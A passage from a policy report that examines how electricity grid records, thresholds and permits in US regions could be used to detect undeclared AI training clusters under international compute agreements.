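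Generators are recorded in much more detail. The same standard requires the maximum and minimum output of each generating unit, and ERAG collects data on how each machine larger than 20 MVA responds to disturbances. A 30 MVA gas turbine therefore has its own entry, while a 30 MW data centre may not. The difference made sense when most loads were small and varied independently.

A new version of the standard, MOD-032-2, takes effect on 1 April 2028. The main changes Herdic describes in *MOD-032* concern small solar plants, batteries and similar resources, so small generators will become more visible to planners. A comparable change for loads would list every customer above 5 or 10 MW separately under its bus, with a field for the type of use.

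#### Working backwards from the total

One customer's load is hard to recover from a substation total. Customers peak at different times, with homes peaking in the evening and businesses during the day, according to EEPower. The 28 MW in the example is therefore less than the sum of the older customers' individual peaks. Even someone who knew all those peaks couldn't subtract them from 38 MW to find the data centre's load.

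Comparing the substation's load across seasons might hint at the data centre's presence. ERAG's models include a spring light-load case, at roughly 40 to 60 percent of summer peak. If the older customers' demand halved to 14 MW while the data centre stayed at 10 MW, the substation would draw 24 MW, or 63 percent of its peak. But a cold store or a water-treatment works could have a similar effect, and the model's figures are forecasts, not meter readings.

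The forecast might not include a data centre that has applied but not yet connected. *A Framework for Streamlining Large Load Interconnection* (Powell, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) cites a survey of 24 utilities on how they treat data centre requests. Ten put the full requested capacity in their forecasts, eight reduced it and six left the requests out. Depending on the utility, the forecast for the example substation could be 38 MW, 28 MW or something in between. Planners could fix this by asking for confirmed and requested load in separate columns.

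Access to the models is restricted because ERAG classes the data as critical energy infrastructure information. Members of the regional planning organisations can get the models under confidentiality agreements, and others can apply through a FERC process. A monitoring body might well get permission, but it would receive the total load at each bus, not a list of customers.

### The 25 MW label in Texas

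ERCOT also combines small loads. Each "load point" in its models can represent several connections that share a location on the transmission network. This helps ERCOT estimate demand where it has no live measurements. A load of 75 MW or more that connects at transmission voltage must have load points that include no other customers.

The modelling standard for loads of 25 MW and more falls between these two treatments, and it adds the customer's industry to location and size. Under the text in ERCOT's *PRS Report* (2025), a committee report on the revision, transmission companies must label a load point with that industry if it includes a single customer with a past or requested peak of at least 25 MW, even if smaller customers share the load point. In the earlier example, the substation's 38 MW would need no label, because the data centre uses only 10 MW. If the data centre used 25 MW and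 everyone else 13 MW, the load point would need a label even though the total is the same.

Part of the revision took effect on 1 June 2025, according to ERCOT's *Partial Implementation Details of NPRR1234* (2025). The labeling requirement was in force by early 2026. In its *Review of end-use industry classification for Load Points* (2026), ERCOT reminded transmission companies to identify, by 1 April, loads that had reached 25 MW since the start of 2025.

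The label also applies to existing sites, so it covers some of the old data centres that ERCOT otherwise knows little about. Companies had until July 2025 to label customers that had reached 25 MW before 2025. New customers get a label before they first draw power, and customers that grow past 25 MW get one by the following April. A site would still be labelled "data centre" if its owner replaced ordinary servers with AI chips, so the label helps identify sites to ask about but doesn't show which ones contain AI clusters.

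ERCOT gave reliability reasons for collecting the labels. Its load forecasts had become less accurate as large loads multiplied, partly because it knew little about customers' equipment and operations. A group of Texas steel mills asked ERCOT to treat the labels as protected information, and the committee's recommended text does so.

A city-owned or cooperative utility may buy its power through a single delivery point, so the transmission company that supplies it cannot see individual customers. ERCOT's rule therefore requires the distribution utility to send the transmission company a list of qualifying customers and their industries by 1 March each year. The transmission company then updates ERCOT's model.

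This is probably the best existing basis for reporting smaller sites, because lowering the threshold from 25 to 10 or 5 MW would need a rule change but no new reporting channel. Cost is a possible objection. ERCOT estimated that the whole revision, including the procedures for loads of 75 MW and more, would cost it $600,000 to $800,000 to implement and about $200,000 a year to run. Lowering the threshold for labels alone should cost ERCOT less, but the estimate does not include the work utilities would do to classify more customers.

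### What the distribution utility still knows

The utility has to know about a 10 MW customer to supply it. Besides the application and the account, the utility's files typically include orders for transformers and switchgear, and interval meter data, which show the site's power use over short periods, often 15 minutes each.

Each of these can be used to correct the others. An application shows only what somebody planned, and Powell and colleagues cite estimates that utilities may receive up to ten times more requests than there will be data centres. An equipment order is better evidence, because transformers are expensive and have to match the load. A 10 MW site would need at least four 3 MVA transformers. Even if the customer buys the transformers, the utility normally needs their ratings to set the equipment that protects its feeder from faults.

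A meter that records every 15 minutes produces 35,040 readings a year, enough to show whether the site is running, when it started up, how fast it grew and whether its demand follows office hours. The readings cannot show whether the machines inside are training an AI model. Steady loads of 10 MW are also common enough that a search by size alone would produce many false leads.

The customer account may not show what the load is either, because the business category that utilities often record describes the account holder. A cluster on a university campus may share the university's account, and a cluster in rented space may appear under the landlord's name. Utilities could ask every new customer above 5 MW what it will use the power for and who will own the main equipment, and ask existing customers the same questions once. Powell and colleagues give 5 MW as an example of a relatively small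 data centre on the distribution system.

#### Privacy and access

Utilities keep customer data confidential because detailed meter readings can show when a family is away from home or how busy a factory is. They generally need a customer's consent, a legal duty or a regulator's order before they share them with outsiders.

Rules on publishing totals can hide especially large customers. Regulators in some states, including Colorado, have used a "15/15" test, which allows a utility to release combined data only if it covers at least 15 customers and none of them accounts for more than 15 percent of the total. In the earlier example, the data centre accounts for 26 percent of the substation's peak, and probably a larger share of its annual energy because it runs day and night. Under this test, the utility could not publish that substation's total. A monitoring body would do better to seek confidential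 access than to argue for weaker publication rules.

Regulators have more access to utility records than the public does. A state utility commission can generally inspect the records of the investor-owned utilities it regulates and order them to answer questions in a case. It often has less authority over city-owned and cooperative utilities, which answer mainly to a city council or to their own members. Retail accounts fall mostly under state rather than FERC authority, so a nationwide search would require many state orders or a new federal requirement.

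Texas is easier to search because ERCOT already receives consumption data for individual service points. The confidentiality chapter of ERCOT's *Nodal Protocols* (2026) covers disclosures to government bodies that oversee cybersecurity, as well as to the state and federal regulators already described. The cybersecurity bodies are the closest precedent for adding an AI monitoring body as a recipient, because they are concerned with security rather than power prices.

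A commission may have the authority to inspect any account but never have asked a utility for a list of all its steady loads above 5 MW. Koopmanschap and Barten accordingly name utility cooperation as a requirement for power monitoring. Under an international agreement, foreign inspectors would also depend on the host country to pass on complete records, so they would need a way to check samples of those records against the utility's own meters.

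### One 60 MW site or six 10 MW sites

The aggregation rules greatly affect a company that spreads its computing over several sites. The table compares three arrangements with the same owner and total demand. The 10 MW sites all connect to distribution feeders and have no generators of their own.

| Rule | One 60 MW site | Six 10 MW sites within half a mile | Six 10 MW sites in different towns |
|---|---|---|---|
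| ERCOT study process, 75 MW | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| ERCOT industry label, 25 MW | Covered | Covered if they share a substation | Unclear |
| PJM register, 50 MW | Covered | Covered | Not covered |
| NYISO proposal, 50 MW | Covered | Covered if also close on the network | Not covered |
| SPP study process, 10 MW at lower voltages | Covered | Each site covered | Each site covered |
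| Proposed EIA survey, 1 MW of IT equipment | Covered | Each site covered | Each site covered |

It is unclear whether the ERCOT label applies to the dispersed sites. The rule includes a single customer that takes power from "multiple substations", which, read literally, could include six data centres in six towns if one company is the customer at all of them. But ERCOT's description of the rule refers to demand "at a site", so the clause may cover only a large plant with more than one supply point. ERCOT could settle this by stating whether a customer's separate sites count together.

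PJM's register adds loads together only for neighbouring sites, which strain the same substations and lines. NYISO's proposal does the same, according to Holland & Knight. Engineers have little reason to add together the loads of six data centres in different towns, because those sites strain different equipment. Even NERC's task force on large loads, which uses no megawatt threshold, counts only facilities "at a single site", according to Powell and colleagues.

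Proximity rules therefore capture a divided campus but miss dispersed sites. A rule that adds up loads under common ownership could capture both, and one Indiana utility's tariff does add up a company's sites. But that tariff applies only when the company's total reaches 150 MW, so it would miss this 60 MW. An ownership rule also requires records of each site, and an operator cannot add up six loads if its records show only the totals for six substations.

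SPP's rule shows the value of a lower size threshold. Its 10 MW threshold includes loads of exactly 10 MW, so all six sites enter the records without aggregation. However, the threshold doesn't connect the six entries, so an analyst could see six medium-sized loads and not know that they had one owner.

The most complete solution combines the two designs. Distribution utilities would report every site above 5 or 10 MW, with its parent company and type of use, and a regulator would add up each company's sites. The regulator would need data from more than one grid operator because a company can have sites in several regions. Proximity would still matter for network studies, but the register would not depend on it.

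The size threshold would also exclude many irrelevant companies. A supermarket chain with 120 stores of 500 kW each uses 60 MW in total, as much as the six data centres. If the regulator added up every account by owner, it would list many retailers, hospital groups and hotel chains. With a minimum of 5 MW per site, none of those supermarkets would appear.

If an AI company rented space from six landlords, the register would still show six unrelated owners, so it would also need each landlord's list of tenants that use more than, say, 1 MW. Landlords often already know how much power their large tenants draw, because these tenants commonly pay for the electricity they use.

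### How much training 49 MW could support

A site with a peak of 49 MW is just below the threshold that FERC suggested and PJM uses. At 1 kilowatt per chip, 49 MW could power 49,000 H100s if all of it went to the servers. After accounting for cooling and other equipment with Epoch AI's ratio of 1.3, it could power about 38,000.

An H100 can perform up to about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second. Real training runs get only part of that, because chips spend time waiting for data and for each other. At 40 percent utilisation, each chip performs about 396 trillion operations per second, or 3.1 × 10^21 in 90 days. The whole site would perform:

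- 38,000 × 3.1 × 10^21, or about 1.2 × 10^26 operations;
- 49,000 × 3.1 × 10^21, or about 1.5 × 10^26 operations.

Epoch AI's more cautious conversion of 1.75 kilowatts per chip would give 28,000 chips and about 0.9 × 10^26 operations. The number of operations is also proportional to utilisation, so it would be a quarter lower at 30 percent utilisation.

These totals are high compared with some of the limits in draft AI agreements. Koopmanschap and Barten list four proposals to prohibit training above a set number of operations. The limit is 10^24 in a proposal by Scher and colleagues, 10^25 in one by Al Ramiah and colleagues, and 10^27 in proposals by Miotti and colleagues and by Aguirre. The next table shows how long H100s would need to reach each limit, assuming 1 to 1.3 kilowatts per chip.

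| Limit (operations) | One 10 MW site | One 49 MW site | Six 10 MW sites working as one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 3–4 days | 14–19 hours | 12–15 hours |
| 10^25 | 29–38 days | 6–8 days | 5–6 days |
| 10^27 | 8–10 years | 20–26 months | 16–21 months |

The last column assumes that six sites can train one model as efficiently as a single site. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) includes "large, decentralized collections of AI chips" among the things that verification must rule out, and Koopmanschap and Barten warned in 2026 that low-bandwidth training methods make compute limits harder to maintain. Neither warning measures how much speed a company would lose by dividing a training run, so the times for six sites are minimums.

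The best design for a register therefore depends on the limit in the agreement. Under a limit of 10^25, a single 10 MW site could exceed it in about a month, so utilities would have to report sites of that size or smaller, whoever owned them. Under a limit of 10^27, one such site would take most of a decade, but six together might take less than two years, so adding up sites by owner matters much more.

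The times will also fall as chips improve. After three years of progress at Epoch AI's rate of 40 percent a year, a 49 MW site could reach 10^27 operations in about seven to nine months. A register could allow for this by recording the number and type of chips as well as the megawatts. The monitoring body could then recalculate each site's computing power whenever the owner replaced hardware.

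## Loads supplied by their own generators

A data centre that uses 120 MW and generates 80 MW on site may appear in an operator's records as 120, 70 or 40 MW, depending on the operator's rules. If it has no grid connection, it may not appear at all. Engineers call generators on the customer's side of the meter *behind-the-meter generation*.

There are three common arrangements:

- An *islanded* site has no grid connection and makes all its own power.
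- A *co-located* site shares a power plant's grid connection.
- A *netted* site draws part of its power from the grid, and the operator subtracts the output of the site's generators from its demand.

### Sites with no grid connection

In June 2026, when the Texas commission approved Batch Zero, ERCOT said that "truly islanded" facilities would generally fall outside its interconnection process. The American Public Power Association reports that ERCOT also said these sites may still have to register with the state commission. The exclusion makes sense for a grid operator because a site with no grid connection can't overload a line. However, the exclusion has no upper size limit, so ERCOT might have no record of a 500 MW islanded site.

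A site that runs on its own turbines but keeps a grid connection for emergencies is not truly islanded, and ERCOT's usual rules could still apply to it.

Oklahoma has gone further than Texas. A 2025 law lets companies that produce their own power from natural gas avoid state regulation, according to KGOU's *Oklahoma's power grid operator plans to expedite connection for certain data centers* (2026). The state's utility regulator may therefore know little about such a site. A state could keep the exemption from price and service regulation and still require a one-page notice from any site that uses more than, say, 10 MW, whatever its power source.

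An existing power plant can also leave the grid to supply a data centre. PJM requires a plant owner that serves a co-located load to name the customer that will take transmission service for it. National Law Review's *FERC Takes Further Action on Co-Located Load, Behind-the-Meter Generation* (2026) explains that an owner unwilling to name a customer may end the plant's connection and supply the load in isolation from the grid. PJM would then have no record of the load's demand, but it would know that the plant had left its system and could ask the owner who will use the power.

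### Sites beside a power plant

Co-located sites leave more records because the plant already has a grid connection. In Texas, the main rule is 25.205, which the Public Utility Commission of Texas adopted on 26 March 2026 to carry out part of Senate Bill 6. It applies when a new large load joins a plant that was registered with ERCOT as a stand-alone generator as of 1 September 2025. The commission reported in October 2025 that a list of these plants had already been published, so a monitoring body could start from that list and ask which plants had since gained a large customer.

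According to the law firm McGinnis Lochridge, the plant's owner notifies ERCOT, which has 120 days from receiving all the information to study the effects on the grid. The commission then has 60 days to approve the arrangement, reject it or set conditions. If the commission does nothing, the arrangement counts as approved, but the notice and the study still exist.

Rule 25.205 exempts plants in which the data centre's parent company already had a majority stake on 1 January 2025. It also exempts plants whose ERCOT registration included a co-located large load when they first started up. These projects may still need an ordinary large-load study, so ERCOT may still have a record of them. To find them, an analyst would have to check the large-load files and generator registrations as well as the cases under the rule.

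The commission's order of 23 July 2026 is an example of what the process can make public. It approved a 260 MW AI data centre beside a 265.5 MW wind farm and required the data centre to be able to shed its full load within 30 minutes in a grid emergency. Utility Dive reports that this was the second data centre planned for the site, and that the two together would use about 525 MW.

With both data centres at full load, the site would draw about 260 MW from the grid in a strong wind and 525 MW in a calm. A meter at the grid connection would therefore eventually record the full demand. With a steady gas plant, it would do so less often, because the grid would supply the whole load only when the plant was out of service.

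In other regions, the definition of a large load determines whether co-located sites count. According to Holland & Knight, FERC's suggested definition excludes them, but NYISO's proposal includes them. NYISO's approach is better for monitoring because a single list can cover both co-located sites and other large loads.

### One site, three figures

Suppose a data centre's servers and cooling draw a steady 120 MW, of which on-site gas turbines supply 80 MW. Its gross demand is 120 MW and its net demand is 40 MW. The table shows the demand that each of four rules would assign to the site, and the number of H100s an analyst might infer from each figure using the earlier whole-site conversions.

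| Rule | Recorded demand | H100s inferred |
|---|---|---|
| SPP, no netting | 120 MW | 69,000–92,000 |
| PJM's existing rule, unlimited netting | 40 MW | 23,000–31,000 |
| PJM's February 2026 proposal, rejected by FERC | 120 MW | 69,000–92,000 |
| FERC's June 2026 decision, netting up to 50 MW | 70 MW | 40,000–54,000 |

Under PJM's existing rule, an analyst who saw only the net figure would miss two-thirds of the computing.

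#### PJM's 50 MW limit

If the turbines fail, PJM has to supply all 120 MW, although it has planned for only 40. In December 2025, FERC found that PJM's tariff did not fully account for loads with their own generation, as the law firm Day Pitney explains in *Federal Energy Regulatory Commission Orders Major PJM Tariff Reforms for Co-Located Load* (2025). FERC told PJM to limit how much load a customer could net at one electrical location.

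PJM proposed a 50 MW threshold. FERC (2026) records that Constellation, the nuclear plant owner, considered it too high. A group of industrial customers and Amtrak, the passenger railway, wanted at least 200 MW. Amtrak relies on more than 50 MW of its own generation to run trains, and Eastman, a chemical company, has 194 MW at its plant in Kingsport, Tennessee. FERC chose 50 MW because that threshold would make PJM plan for more of the load it might suddenly have to serve. With a 200 MW threshold, the example site would still count as 40 MW.

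FERC accepted PJM's 50 MW threshold but not the way PJM wanted to apply it. Under PJM's proposal, a customer with up to 50 MW of generating capacity could net all of its output, and a customer with more could net none. FERC objected that a customer serving 50 MW of load from its own generators could net all of it, while one serving 50.1 MW could net none, even though the two have almost the same effect on the grid. It decided instead that every customer may net up to 50 MW of load. Backup generators that run only when the power system is under threat don't count towards the limit.

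FERC's version is fairer to customers, but PJM's would have given a more complete record of the largest sites. Under FERC's decision, the recorded demand at each location can omit up to 50 MW. PJM's large-load register could solve this by listing gross demand, net demand and generating capacity in separate columns. If it listed only net demand, a 90 MW site with 50 MW of generation would count as 40 MW and fall below the register's threshold.

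The developer EDF Power Solutions warned that the limit would encourage companies to build smaller loads close together. FERC acknowledged the concern but kept the limit. The register's aggregation rule combines affiliated facilities within a mile, and PJM could address the concern by applying that rule to netting.

Net figures will remain in PJM's records for some time, because the limit is not yet in force. Existing customers get a three-year transition, and those with contracts dated 18 December 2025 or earlier can keep the old treatment until the contracts end. Some cogeneration plants, which produce both heat and power, are exempt if the load stops whenever the generator does.

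#### SPP's rule against netting

SPP avoids most of this difficulty because it does not allow netting. In June, FERC criticised the unclear terms for co-located loads in SPP's tariff, according to Mondaq's *FERC Directs Southwest Power Pool To Revise Tariff* (2026). SPP replied that its registration and no-netting rules already make these loads pay for grid support services on the same basis as any other load. SPP should therefore record the example site at 120 MW.

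The rule could soon apply to many sites. An SPP spokesman told KGOU in January that companies were making "multiple plans" in Oklahoma to pair gas-fired plants with large data centres. A state exemption for self-supplied power would not remove a grid-connected site from SPP's records.

#### Recovering the gross figure

Even where netting is allowed, the operator may have enough data to calculate the gross load. FERC notes that PJM requires a separate meter on any generator larger than 10 MW. In the example, adding the turbines' 80 MW to the 40 MW drawn from the grid gives the full 120 MW. Bills could provide another check, because customers that choose PJM's planned contract-demand services will pay for some grid support based on gross demand. These services let a customer limit how much transmission capacity it reserves, and the non-firm version allows a reservation of zero.

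A generator outage would also help reveal the site's full load. If the 80 MW came from four 20 MW turbines and one stopped, the site's grid draw would rise from 40 to 60 MW unless the site shut down some servers. The distribution utility or transmission company could look for jumps like this in its interval meter data and ask the customer for its gross demand.

### xAI in Memphis

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, used gas turbines at its Memphis data centre while it waited for a larger grid supply. When the site opened in July 2024, only 8 MW of power was available there, according to TechRadar's *Elon Musk's xAI supercomputer gets 150MW power boost*. That would run about 4,600 to 6,200 H100s, but xAI was installing 100,000 AI chips.

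Temporary gas turbines supplied part of the difference. West Kentucky Star's *TVA board meets in Murray; approves more power for Musk supercomputer* reports that xAI's supercomputer was already running on them when the board of the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA) met in November. TVA is a federally owned utility that sells power to local utilities in Tennessee and parts of neighbouring states. Its policy requires the board to approve any project that needs more than 100 MW, according to the Memphis Flyer, and the Memphis utility had asked for 150 MW for xAI.

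TVA's board approved xAI's request for power on 7 November 2024, when the site had been open for about four months. The Southern Environmental Law Center criticized the decision the same day in a press release, *TVA dismisses community concerns, approves power agreement for controversial xAI facility* (2024). Louisville Public Media (2024) reported that, according to TVA's chief executive, xAI had agreed to install batteries and to be able to reduce its load within 30 minutes of being asked.

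The site's power use before the vote is unclear. E&E News' *TVA backs Elon Musk plan to power 'world's largest supercomputer'* says the site's demand at the time equaled that of about 100,000 homes and was met partly by turbines. But the environmental group used the same comparison for the 150 MW the utility had requested, so E&E News may have been describing the request. TechRadar reports that xAI could not run all its chips at once until it had the extra power.

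The load was public before the board voted. Fortune (2025) dates Musk's "surprising foray" into Memphis, with plans for a supercomputer, to the previous summer. It is unclear whether a company announcement, a city document or a utility record came first. Memphis is weak evidence that the public would notice an undeclared cluster quickly, because xAI did not try to keep its project secret.

The xAI case is evidence of the limits of grid records. In July 2024, the grid supply available to xAI was about 5 percent of the 150 MW it later obtained. TVA could learn of similar sites earlier if local utilities reported each large customer's total planned demand, including the part the customer planned to meet with its own generators.

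### Air permits, gas and turbines

A site that generates its own power still has to buy generators and, usually, fuel. These purchases leave records outside the grid operator's files.

Air permits are probably the most useful records, because they are usually public and list the location and equipment. Federal permit thresholds are set in tons of pollution rather than megawatts. Under the US Clean Air Act, a new plant in an area with acceptable air quality generally needs a "major source" permit if it could emit 250 tons a year of a pollutant such as nitrogen oxides, or 100 tons for certain types of plant. Turbines running all year would reach 250 tons at about 57 MW if they emit one pound of nitrogen oxides per megawatt-hour, or at about 570 MW if they emit a tenth of that. State and local agencies often require permits for smaller sources too, but their thresholds vary.

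A permit may also contain little information about the load, because the applicant might be a power company rather than the customer, and a plant with spare turbines has more capacity than its customer needs. Agencies could fix both problems by asking who will use the power and how much those users expect to need. Agencies may also treat temporary turbines, like those in Memphis, differently from a permanent plant, which could leave another gap. Requiring a short notice whenever a site brings in more than 1 MW of generation, temporary or not, would close that gap.

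EIA's annual Form 860 provides a public list of generators at plants that have at least 1 MW of capacity and can draw power from the grid or deliver power to it. The 80 MW plant in the example would be listed, but an islanded plant would not. EIA's proposed data centre survey would also cover islanded sites, because its threshold depends on the computing equipment.

Gas supply is a better guide to actual use. A simple gas turbine needs about 10 million British thermal units (Btu) of gas per megawatt-hour, and a cubic foot of gas contains roughly 1,000 Btu. Running 80 MW of turbines all day takes about 19 million cubic feet. An analyst could estimate power output from gas use, but would need to know the type of plant, because an efficient combined-cycle plant could produce about 114 MW from the same gas.

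No general megawatt threshold applies to gas contracts, and most of them are private. Interstate pipelines must publish a quarterly list of customers with firm contracts and the volumes they have reserved. However, the listed customer may be a gas trader or a local gas utility, and tracing the gas further would require information from that company. A utility that supplies both electricity and gas, as the city utility in Memphis does, could compare the two accounts and flag any site with a small electricity supply and a very large gas supply.

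Turbine orders could provide the earliest warning, but no public register of them exists, and a manufacturer may know the buyer without knowing what the power is for. A monitoring agreement could require manufacturers and rental companies to report the delivery address and end user of every turbine above a set size.

Analysts have had some success tracking gas plants planned for data centres. Global Energy Monitor, a research group that tracks energy projects, estimated in January 2026 that Texas had more than 80 GW of planned gas-fired capacity, McGinnis Lochridge reports. About 40 GW of that was exclusively for data centre campuses. Some of those plants may never be built, and some of the campuses will also have grid connections, so the estimate is not a count of islanded sites.

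Permits and fuel bills would probably reveal a 120 MW islanded site that burned gas, because its turbines and fuel use would be hard to overlook. They are less dependable for a 10 MW site, whose permit might be held by a local agency and whose gas might come through an ordinary commercial account. For sites of that size, a requirement to declare computing equipment would be simpler than piecing together these records.

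## Counts and grid incidents that show how much load lies outside the registers

NERC has the best estimate of how much load in the United States is missing from operators' records. If it registers data centres of 50 MW or more at 100 kilovolts, as it proposed in August 2026, its register will miss about 11,300 MW, or 14 percent, of the data centre load it expects by the end of 2027. NERC could count only data centres that utilities or a commercial data company had already listed, so undeclared sites would add to the missing load.

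In July 2024 and July 2026, large groups of data centres in Virginia suddenly stopped drawing power from the grid, and engineers had to work out afterwards why.

### NERC's estimate of what it would miss

*NERC Computational Load Standards* (Brinckman, 2026) gives the figures behind NERC's choice of threshold. The last two rows of the table are the remainders.

| US data centre load | MW | Share of total |
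|---|---|---|
| Active data centres | 41,827 | 53% |
| New load expected by the end of 2027 | 37,675 | 47% |
| Total | 79,502 | 100% |
| Registered with a 50 MW threshold | 68,228 | 86% |
| Registered with a 75 MW threshold | 63,960 | 80% |
| Unregistered with a 50 MW threshold | 11,274 | 14% |
| Unregistered with a 75 MW threshold | 15,542 | 20% |

The higher threshold would leave out another 4,268 MW. If the 100-kilovolt condition applies in both cases, all of that load is at sites of 50 to 75 MW, so there must be between 57 and 85 such sites.

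It's harder to say how many sites make up the 11,274 MW. There would be about 225 if each were just under 50 MW, and about 1,100 if they averaged 10 MW. Some will be larger than 50 MW but connect below 100 kilovolts, such as a 60 MW data centre on a 69-kilovolt line.

The survey that EIA proposed in November allows a rough check, because EIA expects 1,400 respondents with at least 1 MW of computing equipment. If the sites on NERC's register averaged 150 MW, there would be about 455 of them, leaving around 945 smaller sites averaging 12 MW. The 150 MW is a guess, and respondents may not always match sites one to one. Still, the number of unregistered sites is probably in the high hundreds or low thousands, few enough for a regulator to write to all of them.

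The 14 percent is also a forecast. Nearly half the total load did not exist when NERC made the estimate, and new data centres tend to be bigger than old ones. If every new site were above the threshold, the whole 11,274 MW would belong to data centres that are already running, and the share of load outside the register today would be 27 percent. Brinckman gives no equivalent figure for the lower thresholds in NERC's April draft, so it is unclear how much load the August change excluded.

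The earlier whole-site conversions imply that 11,274 MW would power 6.4 to 8.7 million H100s. Most of that load is surely ordinary computing. But an undeclared 10 MW cluster would be less than a thousandth of that load, so nobody could find it by looking for a discrepancy in the total.

#### Two lists with the same blind spot

NERC combined answers from its own alerts to the industry with a commercial dataset from Aterio, an energy data company.

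In its alert *Large Load Interconnection, Study, Commissioning, and Operations* (2025), NERC asked each utility to list at least the loads that met the utility's own definition of a large load. Utilities with no definition, or with one that set no minimum size, were to list loads of 20 MW and above. A utility that used ERCOT's 75 MW threshold could therefore correctly leave out a 60 MW data centre. For smaller sites, NERC must have relied heavily on Aterio. A common minimum of 5 or 10 MW in the next alert would make the utilities' lists comparable.

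The 79,502 MW figure excludes any site missing from both sources. If such sites added 2,000 MW, the register would cover 84 percent of the load instead of 86 percent.

Capture–recapture is a standard statistical method for estimating how many items are missing from both of two lists. Suppose the utilities list 800 data centres, the company lists 1,000, and 640 are on both lists. The utilities' list then includes 64 percent of the company's sites. If it also includes 64 percent of all sites, the true total is 800 ÷ 0.64, or 1,250. The two lists together contain 1,160 different sites, so about 90 are missing from both.

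NERC could do this calculation, but it would have to assume that a site's chance of being on one list doesn't depend on whether it is on the other. That assumption is weakest for the sites an AI agreement would be concerned with. A company that keeps a cluster secret makes the cluster less likely to appear on either list, so the estimate would be lower than the true number of missing sites.

A data hall inside a factory might also go uncounted, because NERC's August criteria apply to sites that "primarily" contain computing equipment and a utility may list the whole complex as a factory. Asking for the megawatts of computing equipment at every large industrial site would include these halls in the count.

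Regional totals can have similar limits. ERCOT reported 5,728 MW of operational large load at a NERC conference in February 2026, according to slides published by NERC (2026). The total covers only loads that went through ERCOT's large-load process, so it leaves out older data centres. ERCOT had not identified the type of some of the loads it counted.

### What utilities did not know

NERC also used its 2025 alert to survey how well the industry understood its large customers. It had analysed several incidents in which large loads unexpectedly cut their demand by more than 1,000 MW, and it wanted to know whether utilities were prepared for more such incidents.

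NERC sent the alert on 9 September 2025 to the registered companies that own, plan or operate the US and Canadian grids, including distribution utilities. They had until 28 January 2026 to answer. US companies had to answer but did not have to follow the recommendations. NERC asked transmission owners and distribution utilities 44 questions about how they defined a large load, their experience with such customers, and how they stayed in contact with them. Lauby (2026), in *NERC Large Load Actions*, notes that NERC also asked for a worksheet and computer modelling files.

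NERC published the results in March 2026. Most companies had not met its recommendations, according to RTO Insider's *NERC* (2026), and NERC warned that their demand forecasts were uncertain because the companies used different definitions of "large loads" and "forecast".

Lee Felter of MRO, the regional body that oversees grid reliability in part of the central United States and Canada, summarises the results in *Large Loads Continue to Reshape Power Grid Planning and Operations*. According to this summary, the companies broadly lacked direct communication with the owners and operators of large loads, which made it hard to get data for their models or to find out what had happened after a disturbance. They also had few recordings of how large loads behaved during disturbances.

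*Large Loads Action Plan* (Dharmawardena, 2026) reports that many companies told NERC they were waiting for, or coordinating with, someone else, usually the regional grid operator. But the operators depend on utilities for most of their information about individual customers. When each expects the other to take the lead, both can easily fail to ask questions such as who owns the servers. A rule naming one organisation to collect each item would fix this.

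These findings are good evidence that utilities knew too little about how their large customers' equipment worked. It is less clear how widespread the problem was, since Felter and Dharmawardena write "broadly" and "many" without giving numbers. The survey is weak evidence about undeclared sites, because a utility could not list a data centre that it had mistaken for a warehouse, and small local utilities that NERC does not register did not have to reply.

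#### The follow-up in May 2026

NERC (2026) issued a second alert on 4 May, at its highest level, and concluded that companies generally lacked adequate procedures for the risks of computing loads, although they had long experience with traditional loads. The alert listed seven "essential actions", with answers due by 3 August.

Two of the requests could be useful for monitoring AI. According to Data Center Frontier's *Why NERC Now Sees AI Data Centers as Grid Actors*, NERC wants planners to collect data on what each facility is used for, including AI training, inference (running finished models), storage or cryptocurrency mining. It also suggests that converting a site to another use, such as from mining to AI training, may call for a new grid study. Most of the thresholds covered so far would miss such a conversion, because the site's load need not change.

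Utilities don't have to carry out either action, and the information would come from the owner. Even so, a planner could justify the question on reliability grounds alone, because a site's demand rises and falls differently when it trains AI than when it hosts websites. If NERC made the question part of a mandatory standard, monitors could use the answers without a new form, though they would still need permission to see them.

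### Counts of data centres and cryptocurrency mines

Before utilities and regulators began collecting this information, researchers had to estimate the number of data centres from industry sources. In *Compute at Scale* (2023), Konstantin Pilz and Lennart Heim estimated that there were about 500 data centres above 10 MW worldwide, and at least 10,000 of 0.1 MW or more.

Those figures are now mainly of historical interest because companies have built so much since, but the ratio between them is still useful. Lowering the threshold from 10 MW to 0.1 MW multiplied the number of sites by at least 20, and most of the additional sites would have been server rooms of no interest to an AI agreement. The more recent official estimates for the EU and the United States, given earlier, use thresholds between those two.

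#### How EIA found 137 mines

Cryptocurrency mines are a useful comparison for AI clusters because they use similar amounts of power and have often opened quickly, with little publicity. In *Tracking Electricity Consumption From U.S. Cryptocurrency Mining Operations* (2024), EIA reported identifying 137 mines, mainly from published sources. It had no estimate of maximum power use for 36 of them. The estimates for the other 101 totaled 10,275 MW, an average of about 102 MW per mine.

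This kind of search is more likely to find large companies that report to investors or attract news coverage, which partly explains the high average. EIA could easily have missed a 5 MW mine in a rented warehouse.

EIA also estimated the total from the Bitcoin network's overall computing rate, which is public. Analysts can use that rate to calculate roughly how much electricity all the network's miners use, including undeclared ones, and then estimate the US share. On this basis, EIA put mining at 0.6 to 2.3 percent of US electricity consumption. The top of that range is nearly four times the bottom, so analysts can't use it to work out how many mines were missing from the list.

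No public network shows AI's total computing. The nearest equivalent is the number of chips sold. A monitoring body that knew how many AI chips had entered a country could compare that number with the capacity of the declared data centres there. If the declared data centres could not hold all the chips, that would be evidence of undeclared clusters, even if the body did not know their location, although chips in storage or in transit could also explain the gap.

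#### Why EIA withdrew its survey

EIA wanted actual consumption data, so in January 2024 it obtained emergency approval from the White House budget office for a mandatory survey of 82 mining companies. The emergency procedure let it skip the usual public comment period. EIA argued that a rise in bitcoin's price had encouraged more mining, which could strain the grid during cold weather.

Riot Platforms, a mining company, and the Texas Blockchain Council, a trade association, sued in February. A federal judge in Texas temporarily blocked the survey, finding that the plaintiffs were likely to show that EIA had not justified the emergency. EIA settled on 1 March, agreeing to withdraw the survey, destroy any answers already received, and go through the ordinary comment process if it tried again.

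The dispute was mainly about procedure, and the court did not rule that the government may never ask miners how much power they use. EIA is putting its data centre survey through a full comment period, which makes the survey easier to defend in court but much slower. A government that might need an urgent count of AI clusters should get the legal authority for it in advance.

### The Virginia incident of July 2024

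On 10 July 2024, a fault on a 230-kilovolt line in northern Virginia caused about 1,500 MW of load to drop off the grid almost at once. Data Center Frontier reported that all of it was data centre load. Reuters later put the number of data centres at 60, an average loss of about 25 MW each.

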